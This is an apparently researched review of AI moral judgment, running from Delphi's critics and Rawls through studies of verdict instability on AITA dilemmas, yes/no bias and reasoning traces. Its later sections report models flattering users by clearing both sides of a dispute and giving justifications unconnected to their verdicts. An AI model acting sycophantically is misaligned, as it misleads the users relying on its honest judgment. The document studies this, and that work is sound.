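*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) compared English language models with two international surveys, covering 55 and 40 countries, on topics such as divorce and homosexuality. The models predicted norms across countries less well than earlier studies had found for English-speaking participants. Fine-tuning on the survey answers improved predictions for other countries but made the models less accurate about English norms.

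Jiang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that Delphi's judgments agree less well with those of people from non-English-speaking countries. Both findings concern old models, and more recent ones were trained on much more text in other languages. New surveys would be needed to test whether these models predict everyday judgments in, say, Sri Lanka, since a model that writes fluent Sinhala may still fail to predict what Sinhala speakers would condemn.

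A model that did well on such surveys would still predict national averages. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another call divorce wrong, a model that labels divorce "wrong" in the first and "acceptable" in the second has learned a real difference between the countries, but its labels contradict 40% of the people in each.

### Six objections to machine verdicts

Talat and colleagues argue that better data and higher accuracy could not fix a system like Delphi. Their paper is the published version of *A Word on Machine Ethics*, and its argument goes roughly like this:

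1. Labels record the judgments of one population at one time. A perfect model would only reproduce what a poll of those people would have found. Whole societies once accepted slavery, and in parts of Europe a majority still holds prejudices against Roma.
2. Many of the labels are not moral judgments. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy. It answered "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee both for Mormons, whose religion has forbidden it, and for pregnant women, who may have medical reasons to avoid it.
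3. A short text leaves out much of the situation. In an experiment that Talat and colleagues cite, people resolved moral dilemmas differently in writing and in virtual reality.
4. An average of opinions is no substitute for debate. Averaging many guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral norms have no such check, and they change when people argue against the accepted view.
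5. A system that outputs moral judgments is normative, whatever its developers call it. To call an act wrong is to rank some ways of behaving above others.
6. A program can't be held responsible. A crowd worker could defend or withdraw a judgment, but the model combines many judgments into new ones that no particular person ever made.

They conclude that automating moral decisions closes off the debate on which ethics depends.

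The argument depends on whether Delphi's outputs are normative. If Delphi only predicts people's judgments, a narrow sample of annotators makes it inaccurate about other people, which is a common problem with a standard remedy, but if it gives guidance, one group's opinions guide everyone.

### The appeal to Rawls

The main defence of Delphi's method draws on John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, a philosopher would present many cases to many people and analyse their judgments for common patterns that reveal their values. The researchers see Delphi as a way to do this at a scale that was impossible in 1951.

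Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for starting from examples rather than rules. First, machines have trouble applying abstract rules, particularly when two conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings. Second, developers who choose the rules impose their own values, and using a large collection of other people's judgments leaves less room for this. The researchers accept that some value-laden choices remain.

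Rawls later changed his method. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person can revise judgments to fit principles as well as principles to fit judgments, and goes back and forth until the two fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This is a good answer to the objection about slavery, because a theory that starts from common opinion can still use a principle such as equal treatment to show that a widespread opinion is a prejudice.

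However, Delphi matches Rawls's approach only loosely. His 1951 paper relied only on the judgments of reasonable and informed people who could sympathize with the interests at stake, and only on judgments they had made after careful inquiry, felt certain about and stood to gain nothing from. A quick answer on a crowdsourcing site may meet few of these conditions, and some of the crowd workers who judged the ETHICS scenarios had clicked the wrong button.

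Rawls was also looking for principles that a person could state, apply and criticize, whereas Delphi's patterns are spread over 11 billion parameters, and some of those patterns may not correspond to anything a person would defend. In a commentary for the Carnegie Council, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report that Delphi called it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. They explain such answers as a statistical mixture of opinions about situations described in similar words.

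The third difference is who corrects the judgments. In reflective equilibrium, a person gives up a judgment because they find a principle more convincing. In Delphi's hybrid version, a program makes the corrections using rules and weights chosen by the developers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't complete Rawls's method and present it as a foundation for doing so. That is a fair description of a research project, but it doesn't justify relying on Delphi's verdicts in the meantime.

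Allen and Karlan also complained that the first paper on Delphi dismissed ethical theories and ignored two decades of work on why neither rules nor examples are enough alone. The 2025 version largely accepts this criticism. It cites some of that work and argues for combining rules and examples. Its authors include a philosopher and a moral psychology researcher who were not on the original paper.

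### How good are the other replies?

In the same version, Jiang and colleagues cite Talat and colleagues. They write that critics often stress how individual and personal morality is, which makes teaching it to machines seem hopeless. They reply that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems, so it may be possible to teach machines some moral universals.

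This misses much of the criticism. Talat and colleagues object to the project because they see ethics as a social process of argument, not a private matter. The similarities are also too general to settle everyday cases. Nearly every society forbids murder and values fairness, but commenters who share these norms still disagree about who should pay for a cancelled holiday.

The reply about mixed labels is better. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions, citing psychologists who argue that there is no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. Talking loudly in a library breaks a convention but also disturbs people, so it seems pointless to insist that it belongs to only one category. This argument doesn't cover the soy milk example, though. A person who drinks it despite an allergy is risking their own health, and labeling both this and theft "bad" measures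 two different things.

Advice columnists have always judged situations from short letters, and one advice column is among the Norm Bank's sources. But a columnist can tell the reader what the verdict depends on, as in "if he knew about your illness, then yes, he behaved badly". Delphi returns only a few words, so the objection about context applies more strongly to it. The program that asks Delphi's users for missing facts reduces this problem, but users have to know which facts matter to notice that it asked the wrong question.

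Averaging can help even when nobody can check the answer. Suppose a moral question has a right answer and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, a result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. We can find out whether a crowd is good at guessing the weight of an ox by weighing the animal, but judging whether it is good at answering moral questions takes moral argument. The experiment by Chen and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that votes on a forum are independent.

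Majorities can also contradict themselves when no individual does. Imagine that three people judge the wedding guest:

| Judge | Did she promise to stay? | Would breaking such a promise be wrong? | Did she do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges blames the guest only if she promised to stay and breaking the promise would be wrong, so each judge's answers are consistent. But the majority answers are that she promised, that breaking the promise is wrong, and that she did nothing wrong. A model that predicted every majority answer correctly would reproduce this contradiction. If the judges debated the case, they would notice it, and one of them might change their mind.

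The objection about responsibility seems weaker. When a bridge collapses, people hold its engineers and owners responsible, not the bridge. Developers and companies could answer for a program's verdicts in the same way. Talat and colleagues are right that this becomes harder when a verdict is hidden inside a larger system and when thousands of anonymous workers contributed to it. That difficulty is a reason to require a named person or company to take responsibility and hear complaints, as the law already does for some automated decisions.

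### Reporting opinion or giving advice

Talat and colleagues allow that a model trained on representative judgments might help describe a population's moral views, if researchers justified it by comparison with surveys, behavioural experiments and similar methods. Their objections therefore need testing against both a tool that reports opinion, for example "about 60% of American crowd workers would call this wrong", and one that gives advice, such as "it's wrong".

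| Objection | Tool that reports opinion | Tool that gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| One population, one time | Manageable, if the report names the population and the date | Serious, since the user may belong to another group or the group may be wrong |
| Non-moral labels | Serious, since "60% say bad" may combine different attitudes | Serious, since the user can't tell if the reason is health, religion or ethics |
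| Missing context | Minor, since people in a survey would read the same text | Serious, since the user has to act in the full situation |
| No substitute for debate | Doesn't apply, since a debate can use the figure | Applies if users treat the verdict as final |
| Normative output | Doesn't apply to the wording, though the figure may influence people | Applies |
| No one responsible | Minor, since the researchers answer for their method | Applies until someone accepts responsibility |

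Only the objection about non-moral labels applies fully to both tools. Asking annotators separately whether an act is immoral, unhealthy, against a religion or impolite could resolve it.

A tool that reports opinion can still do harm. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who saw how the verdicts were split weakened their own judgments three times as often as those who were not shown the split. Opinion polls may have a similar effect, and few people would ban them for it. But a model can produce such figures instantly, for any question and without asking anyone, so an error in them could influence people before a survey can correct it.

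Delphi's outputs are worded as advice, although Jiang and colleagues say it is not ready to guide people's decisions. A disclaimer can warn a human reader but has no effect when another program uses the verdict. In one experiment, for example, Delphi selected the most morally positive sentences for automatically written stories, so its predicted judgments served as a rule about what to write.

### When a vote comes close to an answer

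Getting from "most people think it's wrong" to "it's wrong" requires the further premise that the majority is a good guide to questions of this kind. That premise is more plausible for some questions than for others.

For questions of etiquette, predicting people's judgments is often a plausible way to get an answer. Whether it is rude to wear white to someone else's wedding depends largely on what the couple and the guests regard as rude. A model that accurately predicts their opinion, rather than the opinion of Reddit users, therefore comes close to answering the question. Talat and colleagues criticize the mixing of etiquette with ethics, but this mixing adds some of the questions that a poll can answer best.

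Slavery is at the other extreme. It was wrong even where nearly everyone accepted it, and the enslaved people, whose interests mattered most, had no vote. Many everyday cases fall in between. What counts as breaking a friend's confidence depends partly on local expectations, so opinion is evidence about what the friend was entitled to expect, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the harm to the friend was justified.

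### Outputs with more than one answer

Some researchers have tried to avoid giving a single verdict. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes several people from the Delphi project, describes a model that lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation and indicates whether each supports or opposes the act. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, it might list honesty as opposing the lie and kindness as supporting it. This gives users specific reasons to dispute, which a verdict like "it's okay" does not. But GPT-4 wrote the lists of values that the model learned from, so it is still unclear whose judgments the labels record and which values GPT-4 tends to leave out.

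*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), also led by Taylor Sorensen, distinguishes three ways in which a model could represent many viewpoints. Applied to the wedding guest, they would work like this:

- The model presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply: some people would blame her for breaking a commitment to the couple, while others think guests may leave when they like.
- The user chooses a viewpoint, such as that of a particular religion, and the model answers from it.
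- The model's answers match the distribution of opinion in a population, so it answers "wrong" 60% of the time.

The third is close to what Lourie and colleagues aimed for, and it suits a tool that reports opinion, but it would be a strange way to give advice. If 1,000 people asked about the same situation, about 600 of them, chosen at random, would be told that the guest did wrong, and the other 400 that she didn't. Together the answers would accurately represent the population's opinions, but none of the 1,000 people would have a reason to believe the answer they got.

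Letting users choose a viewpoint respects their values, but it can also confirm their prejudices. Presenting the range of reasonable answers avoids both overriding users' values and confirming their prejudices, but someone must decide which answers are reasonable. For example, some people think that the homeless should have no right to own property. A developer who leaves that view out needs a moral reason, because counting votes only measures how many people hold it.

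## How stable are language models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas?

A language model will give a verdict on almost any forum post, but the verdict may differ if someone rewords the post, changes the instructions or asks again. Researchers can measure this instability without deciding which verdict is right. The results matter both for predicting people's opinions and for giving advice, because an unstable verdict is unreliable for either use.

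### Agreement with the forum and between models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 AITA posts to seven models and asked each model for one of the forum's five verdicts and a short explanation. They compared the answers with the verdict in each post's highest-scoring comment, which the forum treats as official. That verdict was "other party at fault" for 76.4% of posts and "narrator at fault" for 17%.

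They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa and is negative when two sources disagree more often than expected by chance. They ran most of the models three times on every post to see how much each one agreed with itself.

| Model | Agreement with the forum | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.17 | 0.89 |
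| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.71 |

The two most negative scores mainly reflect how often the models chose certain labels. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79.2% of posts, and Mistral chose "no one" or "everyone" in about three quarters of them.

Even GPT-4's score is modest. Given how often GPT-4 and the forum used each verdict, an alpha of 0.34 corresponds to agreement on roughly 73% of posts. A program that always answered "other party at fault" would agree with the forum on 76.4%, but its alpha would be slightly negative because it would never identify a narrator who was at fault, while GPT-4 identified some.

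The models agreed with each other less than GPT-4 agreed with the forum, with no pair scoring above 0.33. In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety, and told her to do it herself. The seven models gave four different verdicts. The top comment blamed the woman, saying the stakes were too high for a lesson in self-confidence. Most of the models' explanations missed this point.

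The models did better as a group. When more of the seven blamed the narrator, a larger share of commenters did too. Disagreement among models may therefore indicate that people also disagree, which is harder to infer from a single model. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match human judgments where most people agree but fail to capture the range of views where they don't.

These seven models are now old, but later ones still often disagree about who was in the wrong. In the study described next, each pair of the four later models tested gave the same verdict on 63 to 77% of posts, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.62.

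### Altering the story

The same two researchers then tested what it takes to change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 altered versions of each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged them all, which gave 129,156 judgments. The alterations belong to three families:

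- Surface edits remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one.
- Point-of-view changes retell the post in the third person, or keep the first person but remove all traces of the forum.
- Persuasive additions insert a remark that favours or harms the narrator, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the verdict changes when the text does not. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different verdicts on the same post. If 8% of verdicts flip after an edit to the weather described in a post, and 8% also flip without any edit, the edit may have had no effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore ran every model three times on the original posts. Their "noise floor" is the share of posts that did not get the same verdict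 all three times.

| Model | No change (noise floor) | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, while changes of point of view clearly do.

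The first conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the columns measure slightly different things. The noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs. The other columns compare one new run with the most common verdict of those three, which gives chance fewer opportunities. Suppose a model answers "no one at fault" to a certain post 70% of the time and "narrator at fault" 30% of the time. Three runs will fail to agree 63% of the time, since

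$$1 - 0.7^3 - 0.3^3 = 0.63$$

but a single new run will contradict the most common of the three only about 39% of the time. If only two verdicts compete on each post, a noise floor of 8.3% corresponds to a flip rate between about 3% and 5.5%. The 7.5% for surface edits is above that range, so these edits probably do change some verdicts. GPT-4.1 flipped nearly twice as often after surface edits as its noise floor even without this correction.

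### Which verdicts flip

In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, "other party at fault" was by far the most stable verdict, with a flip rate of 8.9%. "No one at fault" and "everyone at fault" flipped about half the time. The study gives 54.0% for "no one" in one place and 30.2% in another, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. In 58% of all flips, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse.

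Repeating the question gives some warning. For 200 posts, the researchers collected 15 verdicts from each model and computed the normalized entropy,

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\ln 5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the 15 runs that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they divide evenly among the five verdicts. Twelve runs for one verdict and three for another give 0.31. At an entropy of 0.05, the predicted flip rate under altered text was 15 to 25%, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was 35 to 55%.

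A user who gets different answers to the same question should not rely on any of them. But consistent answers are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, but changed 17.2% of its verdicts when the point of view changed.

### Was it the point of view?

Retelling the dilemmas in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. For example, "my ex gave me his old gaming chair" became a story about "the main person" and their partner. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant. Treating it this way is partly reasonable, since a first-person account shows how the narrator sees the quarrel, and a neutral retelling may remove some of that.

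However, the first-person versions, whose narrator still says "I", flipped 21.3% of verdicts. These versions changed the forum language from "Am I the asshole?" to "Am I at fault?", and the model chose from new labels, such as "at fault" instead of "you're the asshole". Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault, but few people would call them an asshole for it. Switching to the third person adds only six percentage points to the flip rate, so most of the 24.3% may come from the new labels and the general rewriting. A cleaner test would use the same question and labels for every version.

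The rewriting seems to have been fairly accurate. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts of all kinds and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. One noted unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, but the figures imply that they had only one of these posts in common, so it is unclear how common small distortions were.

### Changes that add evidence

A low flip rate is a good sign when the altered detail shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the weather, but possibly a bad one when the detail may well matter, such as whether the narrator has done the same thing before.

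| Alteration | Flip rate | Does it change the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial detail changed | 6.9% | No |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 8.1% | No |
| Sentence removed | 7.9% | Sometimes |
| "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% | Slightly, as second-hand opinion |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% | Slightly, as second-hand opinion |
| "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% | Yes, about the narrator's attitude |
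| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% | Yes, about the narrator's attitude |
| "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% | Yes, about the other party |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% | Yes, about the narrator |

The right-hand column is a matter of judgment, and individual cases can be hard to classify. One surface edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. Gemini was told to remove something inessential, but a reader might well think her weight mattered to the quarrel.

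Van Nuenen and Sachdeva illustrate the persuasive additions with a post about tea. The narrator's girlfriend often becomes very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her to change her mind. She was upset and felt judged. Three models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was the asshole for questioning her decision, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The three models that had blamed no one switched to "narrator at fault", the opposite of what we would expect if models simply sided with the user. Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic".

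The edit added a claim of innocence, but it also removed the narrator's doubt. A man who wonders whether he went too far seems more considerate than one who is sure he didn't, so many people would probably judge the second a little more harshly. In another post, the same kind of edit removed "I felt bad for blowing up", a sign of remorse. Across all posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points. The largest shift, 4.3 points, came from remarks that other people blamed the narrator.

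Other people's opinions also change people's judgments, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues in the previous section showed. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask people to judge the altered posts, so their study can show that an added remark changes a model's verdict, but not whether the model responds to it more than people do, less or about the same.

### Changing the instructions

A developer who builds an advice tool has to decide how to ask the model for its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared their usual instructions, which ask for a verdict followed by an explanation, with three alternatives. One asks for the explanation first. Another moves the instructions to the system message, the part of the input where developers usually describe a model's task. The last gives no instructions at all, so the model receives only the post and replies as it likes. On 100 unaltered posts,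 the verdicts differed from the usual ones this often:

| Model | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |

On the full sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three alternatives. Most of this disagreement comes from the condition without instructions. For the three formats that ask for a verdict, the published agreement figures for the four models average about 61%.

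The study concludes that instructions matter more than anything else it tested. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose the 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. Three quarters of the sample therefore had one of the three less stable verdicts, compared with about 44% of all verdicts on the original posts. Any change, or chance alone, would flip more verdicts in such a sample. The published prompts for the system message also word the definitions a little differently, so the position of the instructions was not the only change. Even so, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts in response to a decision that most users would never know about.

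When the models received no instructions, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies gave no verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice, although the posts asked who was in the wrong.

These figures depend on an automatic classifier, which assigned each free reply to one of the five verdicts. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on this task (kappa 0.57), and the classifier agreed with them less well (0.36 and 0.47). It also chose "no verdict" for 40% of the replies in this check, while the annotators chose it for 15 to 19%. But even if every reply without a verdict had blamed the narrator, the share of replies blaming the narrator would be 30.2%, still well below 38.2%. The annotators also agreed much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all (kappa 0.76). The drop is therefore probably real, though its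 size is uncertain.

A drop in blame also doesn't necessarily mean the model's judgment has changed. A person who would tick "narrator at fault" on a form might tell a friend "I'd call her and apologize", which a classifier may not count as blame.

The study's abstract and main text give different figures for several results, including how well the entropy of repeated answers predicts flips (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 in one and 0.23 to 0.49 in the other). Newer versions have replaced all four models it tested. No one seems to have directly repeated the study with models from 2026, though several studies have tested newer models on narrower questions.

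### Inaction and the word "no"

Suppose a man has found his sister's fiancé on a dating app and asks a model, "Should I tell her?" If the model answers "no", the answer may reflect a judgment about this case, a general bias towards inaction, or a bias towards the word "no". This question can't separate these explanations, because "no" also recommends inaction. Asking "Should I keep it to myself?" helps, because "no" then recommends telling her.

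When Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models and people in this way in 2025, the models often gave the same answer to opposite questions, much more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes research in which models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently preferred inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, and answered "no" more often than "yes".

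Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied the second tendency in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 established dilemmas and 1.35 million questions. The basic calculation needs two versions of a question. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports an action when "yes" expresses support ("Do you approve of telling her?"), and $p_-$ the probability when "no" expresses it ("Do you oppose telling her?"). Then

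$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's attitude to the action, and $b$ estimates its bias toward answering "yes". Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and "no" to the second 90% of the time. Then $z$ is 0.2, which is mild support for telling her, and $b$ is −0.6, which is a strong bias toward "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model opposed telling her.

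Claude Sonnet 4.5, without step-by-step reasoning, had an average $b$ of −0.91, close to the extreme of −1. This figure is less exact than the others because some of the model's answers were unusable. Huang also reversed the order of the two answers, and could then attribute −0.70 of the average to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position.

Other models were biased even though they looked balanced. GPT-5.6-Luna's $b$ was only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what, the model had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. In the ordinary format, an opposite bias against the word "yes" may have offset this.

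Huang's simple remedy was to have the models state in their own words which of two courses they would take, and to have other models record the choice. The models chose one in 97.5% of replies, and two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. So free text was not what made the replies in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study so hard to classify. Their models received only the request in the post, whereas Huang asked for a decision between two courses.

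Huang's results concern how a question is asked, and they cover only 20 familiar dilemmas, most of them more dramatic than an everyday quarrel. They don't show whether newer models still prefer inaction.

### Does reasoning first help?

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning focuses a model on the facts of the case, its verdict should depend less on the instructions.

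Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on their 1,200 texts and reported an overall flip rate of 19.4%. The most useful comparisons are between versions of the same model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three verdict-seeking formats in 69.2% of cases with reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3, did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% to 58.9%), but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

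Three of the models reveal their reasoning, and the researchers had another model classify 9,819 of these traces. In 58.3%, the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before it had considered both parties properly. Most traces also contained some kind of second look, but only 28.4% contained one that could plausibly have changed the verdict. The differences between models were large. Half of Claude's traces contained a serious check, compared with 14% for QwQ-32B, whose second thoughts were mostly phrases like "but wait" that led nowhere. (The main text gives a much lower figure for second looks of any kind, 45.8% rather than 85.6%, so these shares depend a lot on how one counts.)

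Verdicts were less stable when models checked their reasoning. When a model's traces contained checks under all three formats, its verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when none did. If one model checked its reasoning about a post, the others usually did too, which suggests that difficult posts cause both the checking and the changes of verdict.

Huang found larger benefits from reasoning in some models. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" 0.70 closer to zero and reduced GPT-5.6-Luna's pull toward affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. But in one version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning nearly removed the effect of position and left the pull of the word. Reasoning may help most with preferences for a certain word or place on the page, and less when a case is hard and the instructions determine the verdict.

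### Siding with whoever asks

In most quarrels, only one party describes the case to the model. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts justify. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, tested for it by presenting AITA conflicts from both sides:

1. Take a post whose narrator the forum cleared.
2. Write a second version in which the other party tells the story.
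3. Ask the model about each version separately.
4. Count the pair as sycophantic if the model clears both narrators.

In an earlier test, models cleared both sides of a dispute in nearly half of the cases. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs, using each model both through the programming interface that researchers normally use and through the website that ordinary users see. The results depended heavily on the access method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but 43.0% on its website, while ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often on its website. The cause is unknown, though companies often add their own instructions on their websites. Nearly all studies of moral verdicts use the programming interface,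 so their results may not describe what the public gets.

Instructions can also make a model sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant told to adopt a strongly sycophantic persona cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 pairs (62.7%).

A model can clear both sides without contradicting itself. Klem and Peters allowed only two answers, "you're the asshole" and "not the asshole", so the only way to judge that no one was to blame was to clear both narrators. The two versions can also contain different information. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, it was a "much-needed" night out with coworkers, and her need for a break is some reason to judge her more kindly.

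General leniency has the same effect. A model that ignored the stories and cleared 75% of narrators at random would clear both sides in 56% of pairs. Researchers could measure sycophancy more directly by also giving the model a neutral account of each conflict, with all the facts from both versions, and counting how often it switches from its verdict on the neutral account to one that favours the narrator.

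### Warmth and deference

Cheng and colleagues also score single replies for three other signs of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, softening criticism, and accepting the user's description of the situation. Models were more sycophantic than people by these measures. But a tactful person might validate a friend's feelings and soften the criticism while still telling the friend that they behaved badly.

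Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether measures of sycophancy count tact as deference. They use "receptiveness" to mean showing that you understand another person's view, whether or not you agree with it. They took AITA comments that told narrators they were in the wrong and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. A measure that rises when only the tone changes can't reliably show whether a model gives in to the user.

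They also asked 200 people to compare original replies with receptive versions that gave the same verdict. On a seven-point scale, people rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher. The difference was only 0.13 for model-written replies, perhaps because these were already polite. Participants also thought the narrator would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, but they were onlookers, and a narrator who has just been criticized may react differently.

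*FIGS* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the three measures and adds that they cover only one reply at a time. In a conversation, a model may start with a fair judgment and weaken it each time the user objects, which a score for a single reply would miss.

Neither criticism applies in the same way to the two-sided test, which measures verdicts, not tone. The same distinction matters for interpreting Klem and Peters's results. All four models softened their criticism more on their websites, which may be politeness, but clearing both parties more often is harder to justify.

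Isley and colleagues found that asking a model to be more receptive can also make it more deferential. When they had the model settle on its own judgment before writing a receptive reply, its replies became much more receptive without its verdicts becoming more deferential. However, that judgment can still depend on how someone worded the question.

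## Do the models' reasons support their verdicts?

A model can give the same verdict every time, agree with most people and still have no good reason for its answer. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's ladder, promises to bring it back by Saturday and keeps it for another week. Two models both answer that he is at fault, and each adds an explanation:

- He is at fault because his neighbour was counting on having the ladder on Saturday.
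- He is at fault because his neighbour is older than he is.

Both models get full marks on a test that scores only verdicts, but their explanations can support different verdicts when the facts change. If the neighbour calls on Friday to say he won't need the ladder until next month, the first explanation no longer supports blaming the man. The second still does, because it depends on age, which the call doesn't change.

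Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. The analogy isn't perfect, because mathematicians can prove which answer is right, but it explains why predicting people's answers and reasoning well are different skills.

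In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, while 33 had the models give justifications and 23 tested whether models weigh the morally relevant features of a case. Only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

When asked to justify a verdict, a model may give an excellent explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached that verdict. Researchers can grade the explanation by reading it, but to find out what produced the verdict, they have to change the case and see whether the verdict changes, or look inside the model.

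### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues split moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and recognizing what further information would help. They ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025.

In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 vignettes from published studies. Another 590 people then chose the better answer in each pair on each skill. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes, adapted from an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. GPT-4o rewrote the narratives to remove morally loaded language, so that the relevant facts no longer stood out. Professional philosophers also answered these, and 586 people compared the answers.

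The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which sports statisticians use to rank teams. It gives each system a strength $\beta$, here with the public's answers fixed at 0. The probability that raters prefer a system's answer to the public's is then

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1 + e^{\beta}}$$

Converted in this way, the results for identifying relevant features are:

| Model | Preferred to the public's answer, published vignettes | Preferred to the public's answer, new vignettes |
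|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the public on any skill. On the new vignettes, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. The models and the public did not differ significantly in giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Kilov and colleagues infer that standard vignettes make models look better than they are, because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter.

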